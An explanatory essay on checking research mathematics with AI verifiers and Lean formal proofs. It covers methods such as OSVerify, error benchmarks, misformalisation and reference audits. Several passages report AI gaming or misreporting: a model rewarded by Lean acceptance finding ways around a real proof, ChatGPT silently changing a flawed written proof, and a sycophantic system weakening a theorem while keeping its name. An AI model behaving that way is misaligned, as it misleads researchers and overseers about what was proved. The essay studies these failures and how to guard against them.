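A single yes-or-no verdict from gpt-oss-120b failed this test on the research problems because it rejected more than 5 per cent of the valid solutions. Such a verdict has no setting to make it more lenient, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every solution and catch no errors.

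Voting provides such a setting, because the checker collects 16 separate verdicts from the model and rejects a solution only if enough of them are negative. This caught 35.9 per cent of the invalid research solutions within the ceiling. More votes did not help. In a separate run, going from 16 to 64 votes left the catch rate on research solutions at 35.6 per cent and lowered it on competition problems from 41.4 to 39.7 per cent.

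Extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a proof. Suppose it rejects a plausible but wrong proof 30 per cent of the time and an unusual but correct proof 40 per cent of the time. After a thousand votes on each, the shares of votes to reject will be very close to 30 and 40 per cent, so any threshold low enough to catch the wrong proof will also reject the correct one.

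### Proposing errors and judging them one at a time

Nie and colleagues' own method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that it is easier to check a specific objection than to find one in a whole proof. For example, expert annotators had marked as valid a test solution which stated that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run right across the big rectangle. But if you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the bottom half vertically, no three pieces share a corner, and the vertical cut stops halfway up. This counterexample takes a minute to confirm, but the annotators had missed it. Nie and colleagues relabelled this solution and four others as invalid.

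OSVerify works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution in two at a natural break, then splits each half again unless it is too short. With the whole solution included, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, a model lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It still sees the full text, because a fragment read alone can seem to lack definitions that appear elsewhere.
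3. In a separate request, a model receives one proposed error and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The system repeats this 16 times for every proposed error.
4. The system rejects the solution if at least one error gets enough "substantial" verdicts.

If *G*(*x*, *y*) is the set of errors proposed for a solution *y* to a problem *x*, the rule is

reject *y* ⇔ the judging step confirms that some *e* in *G*(*x*, *y*) invalidates *y*.

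To make "confirms" precise, let *p*(*x*, *y*, *e*) be the probability that the judging model calls error *e* substantial, which the system estimates from the 16 verdicts. The solution's score is the highest of these values,

*s*(*x*, *y*) = max *p*(*x*, *y*, *e*) over all *e* in *G*(*x*, *y*),

and the system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold *t*. If three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 "substantial" verdicts out of 16, the score is 15/16, or about 0.94. A solution with no proposed errors scores zero.

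The formula takes the maximum rather than the average because one fatal error invalidates a proof, no matter how many baseless objections are raised alongside it. But each additional objection is another chance to reject a sound proof by mistake, so the method depends heavily on the judging step. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the judging model on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label.

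### Results at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate

The table gives catch rates for gpt-oss-120b with the false-alarm rate capped at 5 per cent. The Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates, and Hard2Verify is a set of 200 expert-labelled, model-written solutions to difficult problems.

| Problems | One verdict | 16 votes | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
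| Putnam | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof (research) | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Extra computing does not explain the gain from OSVerify, even though OSVerify makes many more requests than a single verdict requires. When Nie and colleagues gave each method about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting caught 41.4 per cent of the invalid solutions and OSVerify caught 86.2 per cent.

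The research figures rest on few solutions. Only 35 are valid, so a 5 per cent ceiling on false rejections allows just one, and a single unusual solution can shift both the threshold and the catch rate. Nie and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same solutions they used to measure performance, which inflates the results for both voting and OSVerify.

A more realistic test on the Putnam problems used 100 other valid solutions to set the threshold. OSVerify caught 45 of 58 invalid solutions and rejected two of 50 valid ones. Voting caught none, because even 16 negative verdicts out of 16 were not enough to reject a solution at that threshold. There is no such test for the research problems, where it would matter most.

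### How much expert time a filter saves

Suppose experts review every candidate that passes the filter. Let *v* be the share of candidates that are valid, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The average number of expert reviews for each valid result kept is

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*) / (*v*(1 − *f*)).

The 1 counts the review of the valid result, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates that get through for each valid one. If 5 per cent of candidates are valid and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, then 1 − *v* and 1 − *f* are both 0.95 and cancel. Voting then needs 1 + 0.641/0.05 ≈ 13.8 reviews per valid result, and OSVerify needs 1 + 0.42/0.05 = 9.4.

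With 2,000 candidates, of which 100 are valid, the numbers are these:

| Filter | Valid candidates kept | Invalid candidates passed | Reviews per valid result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Voting | 95 | 1,218 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 95 | 798 | 9.4 |

OSVerify would save more than half of the experts' work but discard five valid results. Only 95 of the 893 candidates that pass are valid, about 11 per cent, so a pass makes a candidate worth checking but is weak evidence that it is valid. A careful author's paper that passes is much more likely to be valid than a passing candidate from thousands of raw attempts by a model, because few of the raw attempts are valid to begin with.

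### Trials on research papers

For real manuscripts, Nie and colleagues switched to stronger models. The automated reviewer OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, including papers on Kakeya sets and on the distances between points in a plane. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed, were real and not trivial. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision.

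Such a report would help authors fix their mistakes. Using OSVerify as a filter is more problematic, because rejecting all 11 papers would have discarded 11 conclusions that turned out to hold. Whether those rejections would be false alarms depends on whether the filter is meant to stop every paper that needs repair or only those that can't be repaired. The trial can't provide a false-alarm rate either, because all 11 papers contained mistakes.

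OSVerify does pass some research proofs. Nie and colleagues paired it with an AI agent that solves mathematical problems, and the two systems produced proofs of three open statements connected with the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. OSVerify passed the final versions, and experts then confirmed them.

Another case concerns elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations. Number theorists can map a standard object called a modular curve onto each elliptic curve with rational coefficients. The Manin constant compares two natural ways of measuring with that map, and a conjecture more than 50 years old held that it is always 1 or −1 for the best choice of curve. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) proved this in *On The Manin Constant*. They first show that the constant's absolute value can only be 1 or 2, then rule out 2 with a separate argument.

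An early draft of that paper contained a mistake that the human authors and twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had missed. According to Liu, OSVerify found it while running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and suggested fixes for the three places the mistake affected. OSVerify also found a major error in an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture from 2022. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

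These cases suggest that how a search is organised can matter more than the strength of the model or the number of repetitions. They don't show how often this happens, because the tool's developers selected them, and Liu co-wrote both the OSVerify paper and the paper on the Manin constant. A fair comparison would also count errors that an ordinary AI review finds and OSVerify misses.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician who was not promoting a tool, had good results with a much simpler method. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five papers, and all five mistakes were real. Some were stated theorems that have counterexamples. In one of the mathematician's own papers, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a faulty proof of a theorem that still seems to be true. A co-author had noticed the same fault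 a few months earlier.

Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but a method whose flags were right only 55 per cent of the time would still get that result about one time in twenty. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used a larger sample of published AI papers, experts confirmed 263 of 316 flags, a precision of 83 per cent. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and points out that a paper can contain errors even if the AI reports none.

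### Requiring support for every step

OSVerify passes an argument unless it can confirm an error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) instead requires an agent to show that an argument is correct before passing it. The agent splits a proof into small steps and tries to write each one out in full. For every step, it lists which statements come from the proof itself, which from outside literature and which are elementary background. It has to prove or cite each outside result and confirm that the result applies.

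A step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" only when its expanded version is complete. The agent may call a step "flawed" only if it can point to a definite fault, which it then has to re-examine. It accepts the proof if every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress on the open steps in five consecutive attempts.

Sun tested the agent three times on 21 proofs from First Proof. It rejected all ten invalid proofs each time, including one that the simpler methods had accepted because of its formal style and incorrect background facts. It also rejected three of the 11 valid proofs, a false-alarm rate of 27 per cent. A simpler version, which read the proof sentence by sentence without listing what each step relied on, rejected nine of the invalid proofs and two of the valid ones. Both versions judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Catching one more invalid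 proof may be worth one more false alarm to somebody about to build on a theorem, but less so to an editor with a thousand submissions.

The false alarms came from conventions that the proofs did not state, and a cautious newcomer to the field would probably have raised the same objections. Two valid proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive for matrices of this kind. Another proof relied on a property that researchers in its area take for granted. The agent accepted that proof when Sun supplied the problem's conditions and a reference solution.

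Because there were only ten invalid proofs, a model that caught them all could still have a true catch rate of about 74 per cent. The models may also have seen discussions of these problems, which are public. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that they had. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps, but Sun suspects that it had learned from First Proof material.

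### Tests with known errors

To measure how many of a paper's errors a model finds, not just whether it judges the paper valid, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to find, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

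GPT-5.5 was the best of the systems tested, catching 71 errors at 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, caught 57 and cost about $50 per paper, but it found the most errors that all the other systems missed.

Untrained human reviewers in the BMJ trial found 29 per cent of the major errors in the first paper they reviewed. The comparison favours the models too much, because the papers and errors were different and some reviewers probably stopped looking early. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments that matched no planted error were right, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Litvak used a language model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the results.

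*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes MathErrataBench, a benchmark of naturally occurring errors. It contains 717 errors from 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers. Most come from corrections the authors made in later versions. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 per cent of all the errors, and the ten other models found between 21.6 and 54.1 per cent.

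| Kind of issue | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated condition | 173 | 44% |
| Text claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Other false assertion | 35 | 32% |

GPT-6 Astra did best on the most serious issues, finding 45 of the 47 that would require an essentially new proof or a major loss of content to fix. But it found every listed issue in only 46 per cent of the papers, and it correctly identified an issue's location, type and severity only 42 per cent of the time. A filter that rejects papers only for serious errors needs to judge severity correctly.

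The benchmark does not penalise extra reports. GPT-6 Astra made about 15 per paper, or roughly 3,000 in all, and found 555 of the listed issues. The authors' corrections do not list every error in a paper, so some of the remaining reports are probably right, but nobody has counted how many. The other models made two to seven reports per paper, which must explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lead.

Earlier results were much worse. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark of 91 errors serious enough to prompt a published correction or a retraction, the best model found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and only 6.1 per cent of its reports matched a known error. The two benchmarks use papers of different difficulty, so progress may not explain the whole gap. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports results in between. It tested two checkers on 100 mathematics papers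 whose authors had later corrected an error, and the checkers still missed roughly 40 per cent of the errors after eight runs each.

### Pooling several models

Different models find partly different errors, so combining their reports catches more of them. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the commercial tools raised this to 93. Running the same model three times revealed no new errors. On MathErrataBench, the 11 models together found 90 per cent of the issues, compared with 77.4 per cent for the best single model.

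Pooling would help much more if the models missed errors independently. The chance that all 11 would miss a given issue would then be the product of their individual miss rates,

0.226 × 0.459 × … × 0.784 ≈ 0.0008,

and they would be expected to miss fewer than one of the 717 issues between them. They missed 72. Some errors are hard for every current model, and agreement among 11 models that a paper is sound is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the 72 were minor, but one was serious: a claim in the text that the mathematics did not support. Schwartz met the same problem on a smaller scale when Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in a physics calculation.

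Using more checkers also produces more false alarms, just as running more statistical tests does. If 11 checkers each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound papers, independently of one another, about 43 per cent of sound papers would get at least one flag. Nie and colleagues saw this effect when they rejected a solution if any of 16 verdicts was negative. On the research problems, that rule could not keep the false-alarm rate below even 10 per cent.

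It would be sensible to have several models propose errors and then judge each proposal separately. Nie and colleagues tested part of this on Hard2Verify by adding OSVerify's judging step to the checker from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. When they allowed no false alarms, the catch rate rose from zero to 92.6 per cent. In their main experiments, however, the same model proposed and judged the errors, and a model that misinterprets a definition when proposing an error may well repeat the mistake when judging it.

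### Information that is not on the page

The seven planted errors that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing an analysis plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported every measure. A careful referee would ask about both, because without those statements a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and reported only the ones that worked.

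Models are generally bad at noticing what is missing. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which they struggled to identify what had been removed from a document even when given both versions. A checklist of what a psychology paper should contain would probably catch some of these cases. It would not help with a paper that appears complete but reports only the best of many runs.

### The cost of checking a flag

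A specific false alarm wastes less time than a vague one. Castillo-Ramirez notes that if someone claims a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can check this in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. An objection such as "This step is not justified" is much harder to dismiss, because the expert may have to supply the missing argument. OSVerify therefore instructs the proposing model to quote the disputed passage, explain why it fails and show how the failure affects the conclusion.

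Checking 15 reports on one paper at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours, more than the BMJ's reviewers spent on a whole manuscript. Authors can usually dismiss a bad objection faster than a referee can, since they know what they meant and which conventions they assumed, and this is a good reason to run a language model check before submission. Castillo-Ramirez would also like journals to offer one when a paper arrives and to have referees examine only the concrete objections. When every step has to be right, the alternative is a formal proof, which is still slow and expensive to write for most papers.

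## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it does not

Recent formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step, are mostly written in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Several similar systems are older, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

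### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Slides by de Moura give a small example, the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd.

1. The author defines "odd": a number *n* is odd if there is a *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. The author writes the statement: if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd.
3. The author writes the proof as a series of commands, called *tactics*, each of which simplifies what is left to prove. Here *n* is 2*k* + 1 for some *k*, so the task is to write (2*k* + 1)² as twice a whole number plus one. The author supplies the number, 2*k*² + 2*k*, and an automatic tactic does the algebra.
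4. From these commands Lean builds a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument in which every step applies a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem.
5. A small program, the *kernel*, checks the proof term against the statement. If any step does not follow, it rejects the proof.

A reader has to trust only the kernel. MIT lecture notes describe everything else, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". A tactic may have bugs and a model may suggest wrong steps, but the kernel rejects the faulty proof terms that result. A Lean proof also can't skip the remaining cases by calling them trivial, as several models did in a false proof to get from the plane to higher dimensions. None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a wrong sign had a Lean proof.

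Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. Mathlib rests on the basic rules of Lean's logic and three standard *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. One is a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians already use, and the other two are technical rules about when things count as equal.

In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a lemma's proof. Lean gives a warning but treats the lemma as an axiom. This is convenient during a long project, but any theorem that uses the lemma is not fully proved, even if its own proof looks complete. The command `#print axioms` reveals the problem by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from lemmas.

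### What an outsider should inspect

Lean's manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious authors, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A model rewarded when Lean accepts a file may find a way to get the file accepted without a proof, even if it intends no harm.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions for such files in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

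- **Does the formal statement match the paper?** OpenAI's October release had Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, though a reader who saw "Lean" next to the paper could easily assume it.
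- **Does the code compile?** Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
- **Which axioms does it use?** Anything beyond the standard three needs an explanation. Jason Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, allowed that an author might assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but warned that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".
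- **Does a second kernel agree?** A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 an invalid proof got past the official kernel, and past an outdated copy of the main independent one, because each had a different bug. Developers have fixed both, and the lesson that de Moura (2026) draws in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* is to use current versions of two kernels.

*Comparator*, a free tool, automates most of this. Someone the reader trusts writes a "challenge" file containing the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then builds the AI system's solution in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where hostile code can do little damage. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and checks that it proves the theorem in the challenge file. According to Lean's page for the tool, users can also turn on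 an independent kernel, nanoda.

If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. This holds even if the model is unreleased, its reasoning is secret and its code is unreadable. The remaining uncertainty is whether Lean's logic is consistent and whether the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox work as designed. The same logic and tools are used for every theorem, so many more people have examined them than have examined a new 166-page manuscript.

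A machine-checked proof can greatly reduce how much a reader has to check. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 filled 249 pages, but an index in the release pointed to twelve formal statements, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A mathematician who wanted to know whether the theorems were true could read those twelve statements and their definitions, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proofs.

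Some mathematicians still don't regard a machine-checked proof as giving them knowledge. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes theorems that people have verified in Lean but considers this "basically an appeal to authority" (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). DeMillo and Lipton name "regress", the old worry that a checker needs checking too, as one of three fatal weaknesses of automated proof, alongside specification and utility. Regress is a fair objection to claims of certainty, but trusting a referee's approval is also an appeal to authority, and a much less reliable one. In practice, specification is a more serious problem than regress.

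### When the formal statement is the wrong one

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim it should express. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This is well-formed in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

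This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and the author will eventually wonder why. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to repair the Fermat statement and accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the theorem would be true only because it has no cases. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it under the famous theorem's name.

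The best measurement of how often experts make such mistakes comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). Over ten months, a team that included Buzzard wrote formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look for remaining errors.

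| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Mistake in the team's formalisation | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

Twenty-two per cent of the 50 statements were wrong after specialists had written and reviewed them. With a sample this small, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about one in eight and one in three. The team fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody had found another when they wrote in October.

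In the seven papers with a missing assumption, the printed theorem was false if read literally. One paper states that a certain probability is at most some multiple of the logarithm of a number ℓ. This fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then zero and the probability is always positive. The paper had left out the condition that ℓ is at least 2. Browning and colleagues call essentially all of these slips trivial, and a specialist would supply the condition without noticing, but Lean requires the author to write it down.

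Another collection, Formal Conjectures, consists mainly of open problems. By 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That ratio, about one fix for every seven statements, isn't an error rate, because some statements may have needed several fixes and others may still be wrong. Errors are also harder to notice in open problems. If a statement has a known proof on paper and nobody can make it work in Lean, that suggests the formal version is wrong. Failure to prove an open problem doesn't give the same hint, because people expect it.

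Language models can raise false alarms, but the prompt for the *Annals* audits encouraged them to look for an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof of each statement, which would suggest a misformalisation. A human could then confirm the misformalisation quickly, because Lean would also check the proof or disproof.

Reading a formal statement can also be a large job. When Buzzard wrote in November, one formal version of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet have the definitions it needed. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

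Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that this statement is right. He has a point, because if the code described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, since letting in groups that don't belong would make the theorem easier to prove.

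### When the formal proof is a different proof

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this first with a cubic. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that starts from the factorisation

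*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

and says that both factors are non-negative. This is wrong. At *x* = 0 the right-hand side is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The factor *x* − 1 is also negative whenever *x* is less than 1. The correct factorisation is

*p*(*x*) = (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)²,

which does prove the theorem, because *x* + 1 is non-negative when *x* is at least −1 and a square is never negative.

When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a proof that compiled. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong. In a second test they supplied a correct proof about matrices, and ChatGPT replaced it with a shorter correct one that skipped a step.

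They explain this by noting that such a system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. Nothing rewards the system for staying close to the text. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force acting on the fluid to its Lean code. One lemma in the paper reverses a kind of differentiation and bounds the size of the result. To control *m* derivatives of the output, the lemma requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on *m* + 5.

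The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs break the function into waves, indexed by points *k* on a two-dimensional grid, and add up a bound for each wave. Every extra derivative of the input makes the bounds shrink faster by one power of the distance |*k*|, and reversing the differentiation costs one power. With four extra derivatives, the sum in the paper is

Σ 1/(1 + |*k*|)³,

which is finite, since any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum with the fourth power instead, so it needs a fifth derivative. The paper's sharper estimate therefore looks plausible, but the Lean theorem doesn't establish it.

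A second mismatch concerns the fluid's pressure. The paper and the code bound the same integral by different expressions, derived by different methods, and neither bound obviously implies the other.

Bastounis and colleagues dispute that the written proof matches the Lean code. They accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, and they say they are not claiming that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other, because its lemmas and intermediate steps could contain errors that the formal proof does not.

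A reader who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the formal proof, provided its final statement is the right one, but a reader who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has to check it separately. A formal proof also rules out the worst outcome, a persuasive argument for a false theorem. The abstract's warning that the process may offer "no confidence" in the written argument therefore seems a little strong, although it is accurate for any single step.

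Translating the Lean proof back into English would not show that it matches the paper, since somebody would still have to compare the translation with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. Their result is about all possible texts, and people can still compare two particular ones. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the passage, it took about three minutes to describe each of the Navier–Stokes mismatches, but they found checking its answers by hand slow and delicate.

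### Karagila's objection

One of OpenAI's October papers claims that the axiom of choice does not follow from the Partition Principle, which says roughly that a set can't be split into more pieces than it has elements. Asaf Karagila (2026), a set theorist well known for his interest in the problem, wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* that he had not read the accompanying Lean proof and did not intend to. Some readers thought this disqualified his other criticisms of the paper, and he answered them in the post "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI".

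In January, Karagila had given sycophancy as a general reason to distrust chatbots, in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*. He argued that it leads people without expertise to publish papers with mistakes that only an expert would notice. The post is not about Lean, but the concern also applies there. A sycophantic system might weaken a statement until it could prove it, then present the file under the original name.

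A formal check is designed to work even when nobody trusts the proof's author. Confident or flattering writing has no effect on the kernel's result. A sceptic can write the statement and run the AI system's proof through Comparator without reading the proof. Karagila is right that a mathematician need not read the proof, but someone does have to read the statement, where a model's tendency to produce what the user wants could do harm. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on overseeing AI systems, likewise argues that humans must keep doing this part of the job.

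The statement is harder to read in Karagila's case than in many others because the theorem is about what follows from the axioms of set theory. Before the Lean file can state the result, it has to describe those axioms and what it means for something not to follow from them. A specialist would be the right person to check these descriptions, so there is a gap in the checking if the specialist declines to look.

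Buzzard does not trust every file that compiles. In November he wrote that people had not yet run the necessary tests on many of OpenAI's files, though he had no reason to expect the files to fail. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the operators of a small website report asking the same four questions about 26 of their own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements in the prose on the site's pages, which no kernel could check, claimed more than the files proved.

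### Cost and coverage

Formal proofs used to take a huge amount of work. According to Hales, the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In September 2025 an AI system formalised the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. A year later Anthropic's system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib.

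Buzzard's essay *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes the same change from a specialist's point of view. In 2025, formalising global class field theory, a deep part of number theory, seemed a fantasy. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal proof of the company's counterexample to an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. ChatGPT had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, including proofs of some of the hardest theorems in global class field theory.

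The scarce resource is now often definitions rather than proofs. Browning and colleagues considered all 207 papers that the *Annals* had published since 2020 and rated how hard it would be to state each main result in Lean. They formalised 36 of the 40 easiest and none of the 74 in the two hardest categories. Coverage differed greatly between fields:

| Field | Papers | Main result stated in Lean |
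|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 |
| Lie groups | 16 | 0 |

The team started with the easiest statements, so these figures show where formalisation is convenient rather than where it is possible. OpenAI, for example, formalised a theorem about partial differential equations by writing what it needed that Mathlib lacked. But Browning and colleagues say that in areas such as symplectic geometry and Lie theory, it is often essentially impossible to state a theorem with Mathlib's present definitions, and that filling the gaps will take a long time. AI systems can write definitions much faster than people, but someone then has to review them.

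Once a formal statement exists, a proof often follows quickly. The team's 50 statements went onto a public leaderboard on 17 August 2026, and Lean's developers use Comparator to check each submission. By 2 October, AI systems had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of them, including all 11 in the second-easiest category. The entrants had different budgets and different amounts of human help, so the result is weak evidence of which system is best. But it suggests that authors in well-covered fields could soon routinely attach formal proofs to their papers.

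Most empirical papers will not benefit in the same way, though Lean can verify some of the software that researchers use. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI system that rewrote a widely used compression program and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. In principle, Lean could also confirm that a statistical program computes what its author says it does, or that a conclusion follows from the assumptions of an economic model.

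The axioms of mathematics cannot establish that a patient recovered or that a laboratory measured what it meant to measure. An author could add such a fact to a Lean file as an extra axiom, but the kernel would then check only what follows from it. For the retracted study of ecstasy in primates, the author would have had to add the axiom that the animals received ecstasy.

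## Checking experiments and data by recomputing and rerunning

Checking an experiment requires comparing the paper with something outside its text, such as a database of publications, the files the research produced, or new data. A computer can look up a paper's references in seconds, while collecting new data can take years, so it makes sense to start with the quickest checks.

### Looking up the references

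Most references give a title, authors, a journal and a year, and many also give a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers for each article. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), Hell, Vovk and colleagues used these details to check references that chatbots had suggested for eight research projects.

1. They looked up the DOI in Crossref, a large registry of DOIs, and compared the title, first author, year and journal with what the chatbot had written.
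2. If the DOI was missing or did not work, they followed the chatbot's link and took the real DOI from there.
3. If the link was dead too, they searched for the title. They counted the reference as invented only if this search also found nothing.

Chatbots from mid-2025 invented 3 per cent of the references. Another 64 per cent pointed to real papers but had at least one wrong detail. A program that flagged every mismatch would have flagged two-thirds of the list, and only about one in 22 of the flagged references would have been invented. When Hell and colleagues repeated one of the eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, a 2026 model, they found neither kind of error, though one project is a small test.

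People also make small mistakes in references. About one in four references in medical journals contains an error, according to reviews cited in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). A wrong year or page number is therefore poor evidence that a model wrote the reference list.

Some references are hard to classify even by hand. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers independently sorted chatbots' citations into categories such as verifiable and fabricated, and agreed on 80.9 per cent before discussing the rest. Many of the citations only mentioned a guideline, with too little detail to look it up.

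### A survey of 2.5 million biomedical papers

In the largest search for invented references so far, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues scanned about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, made openly available between January 2023 and February 2026. They reported the search in *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

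Their program checked each reference starting from its identifier rather than its title. According to CIDRAP, it retrieved the record behind the identifier and measured how closely the record's text matched the reference in the paper. It put the mismatches through several filters, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for those that remained. A reference found in none of the four counted as fabricated, while a real paper cited with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

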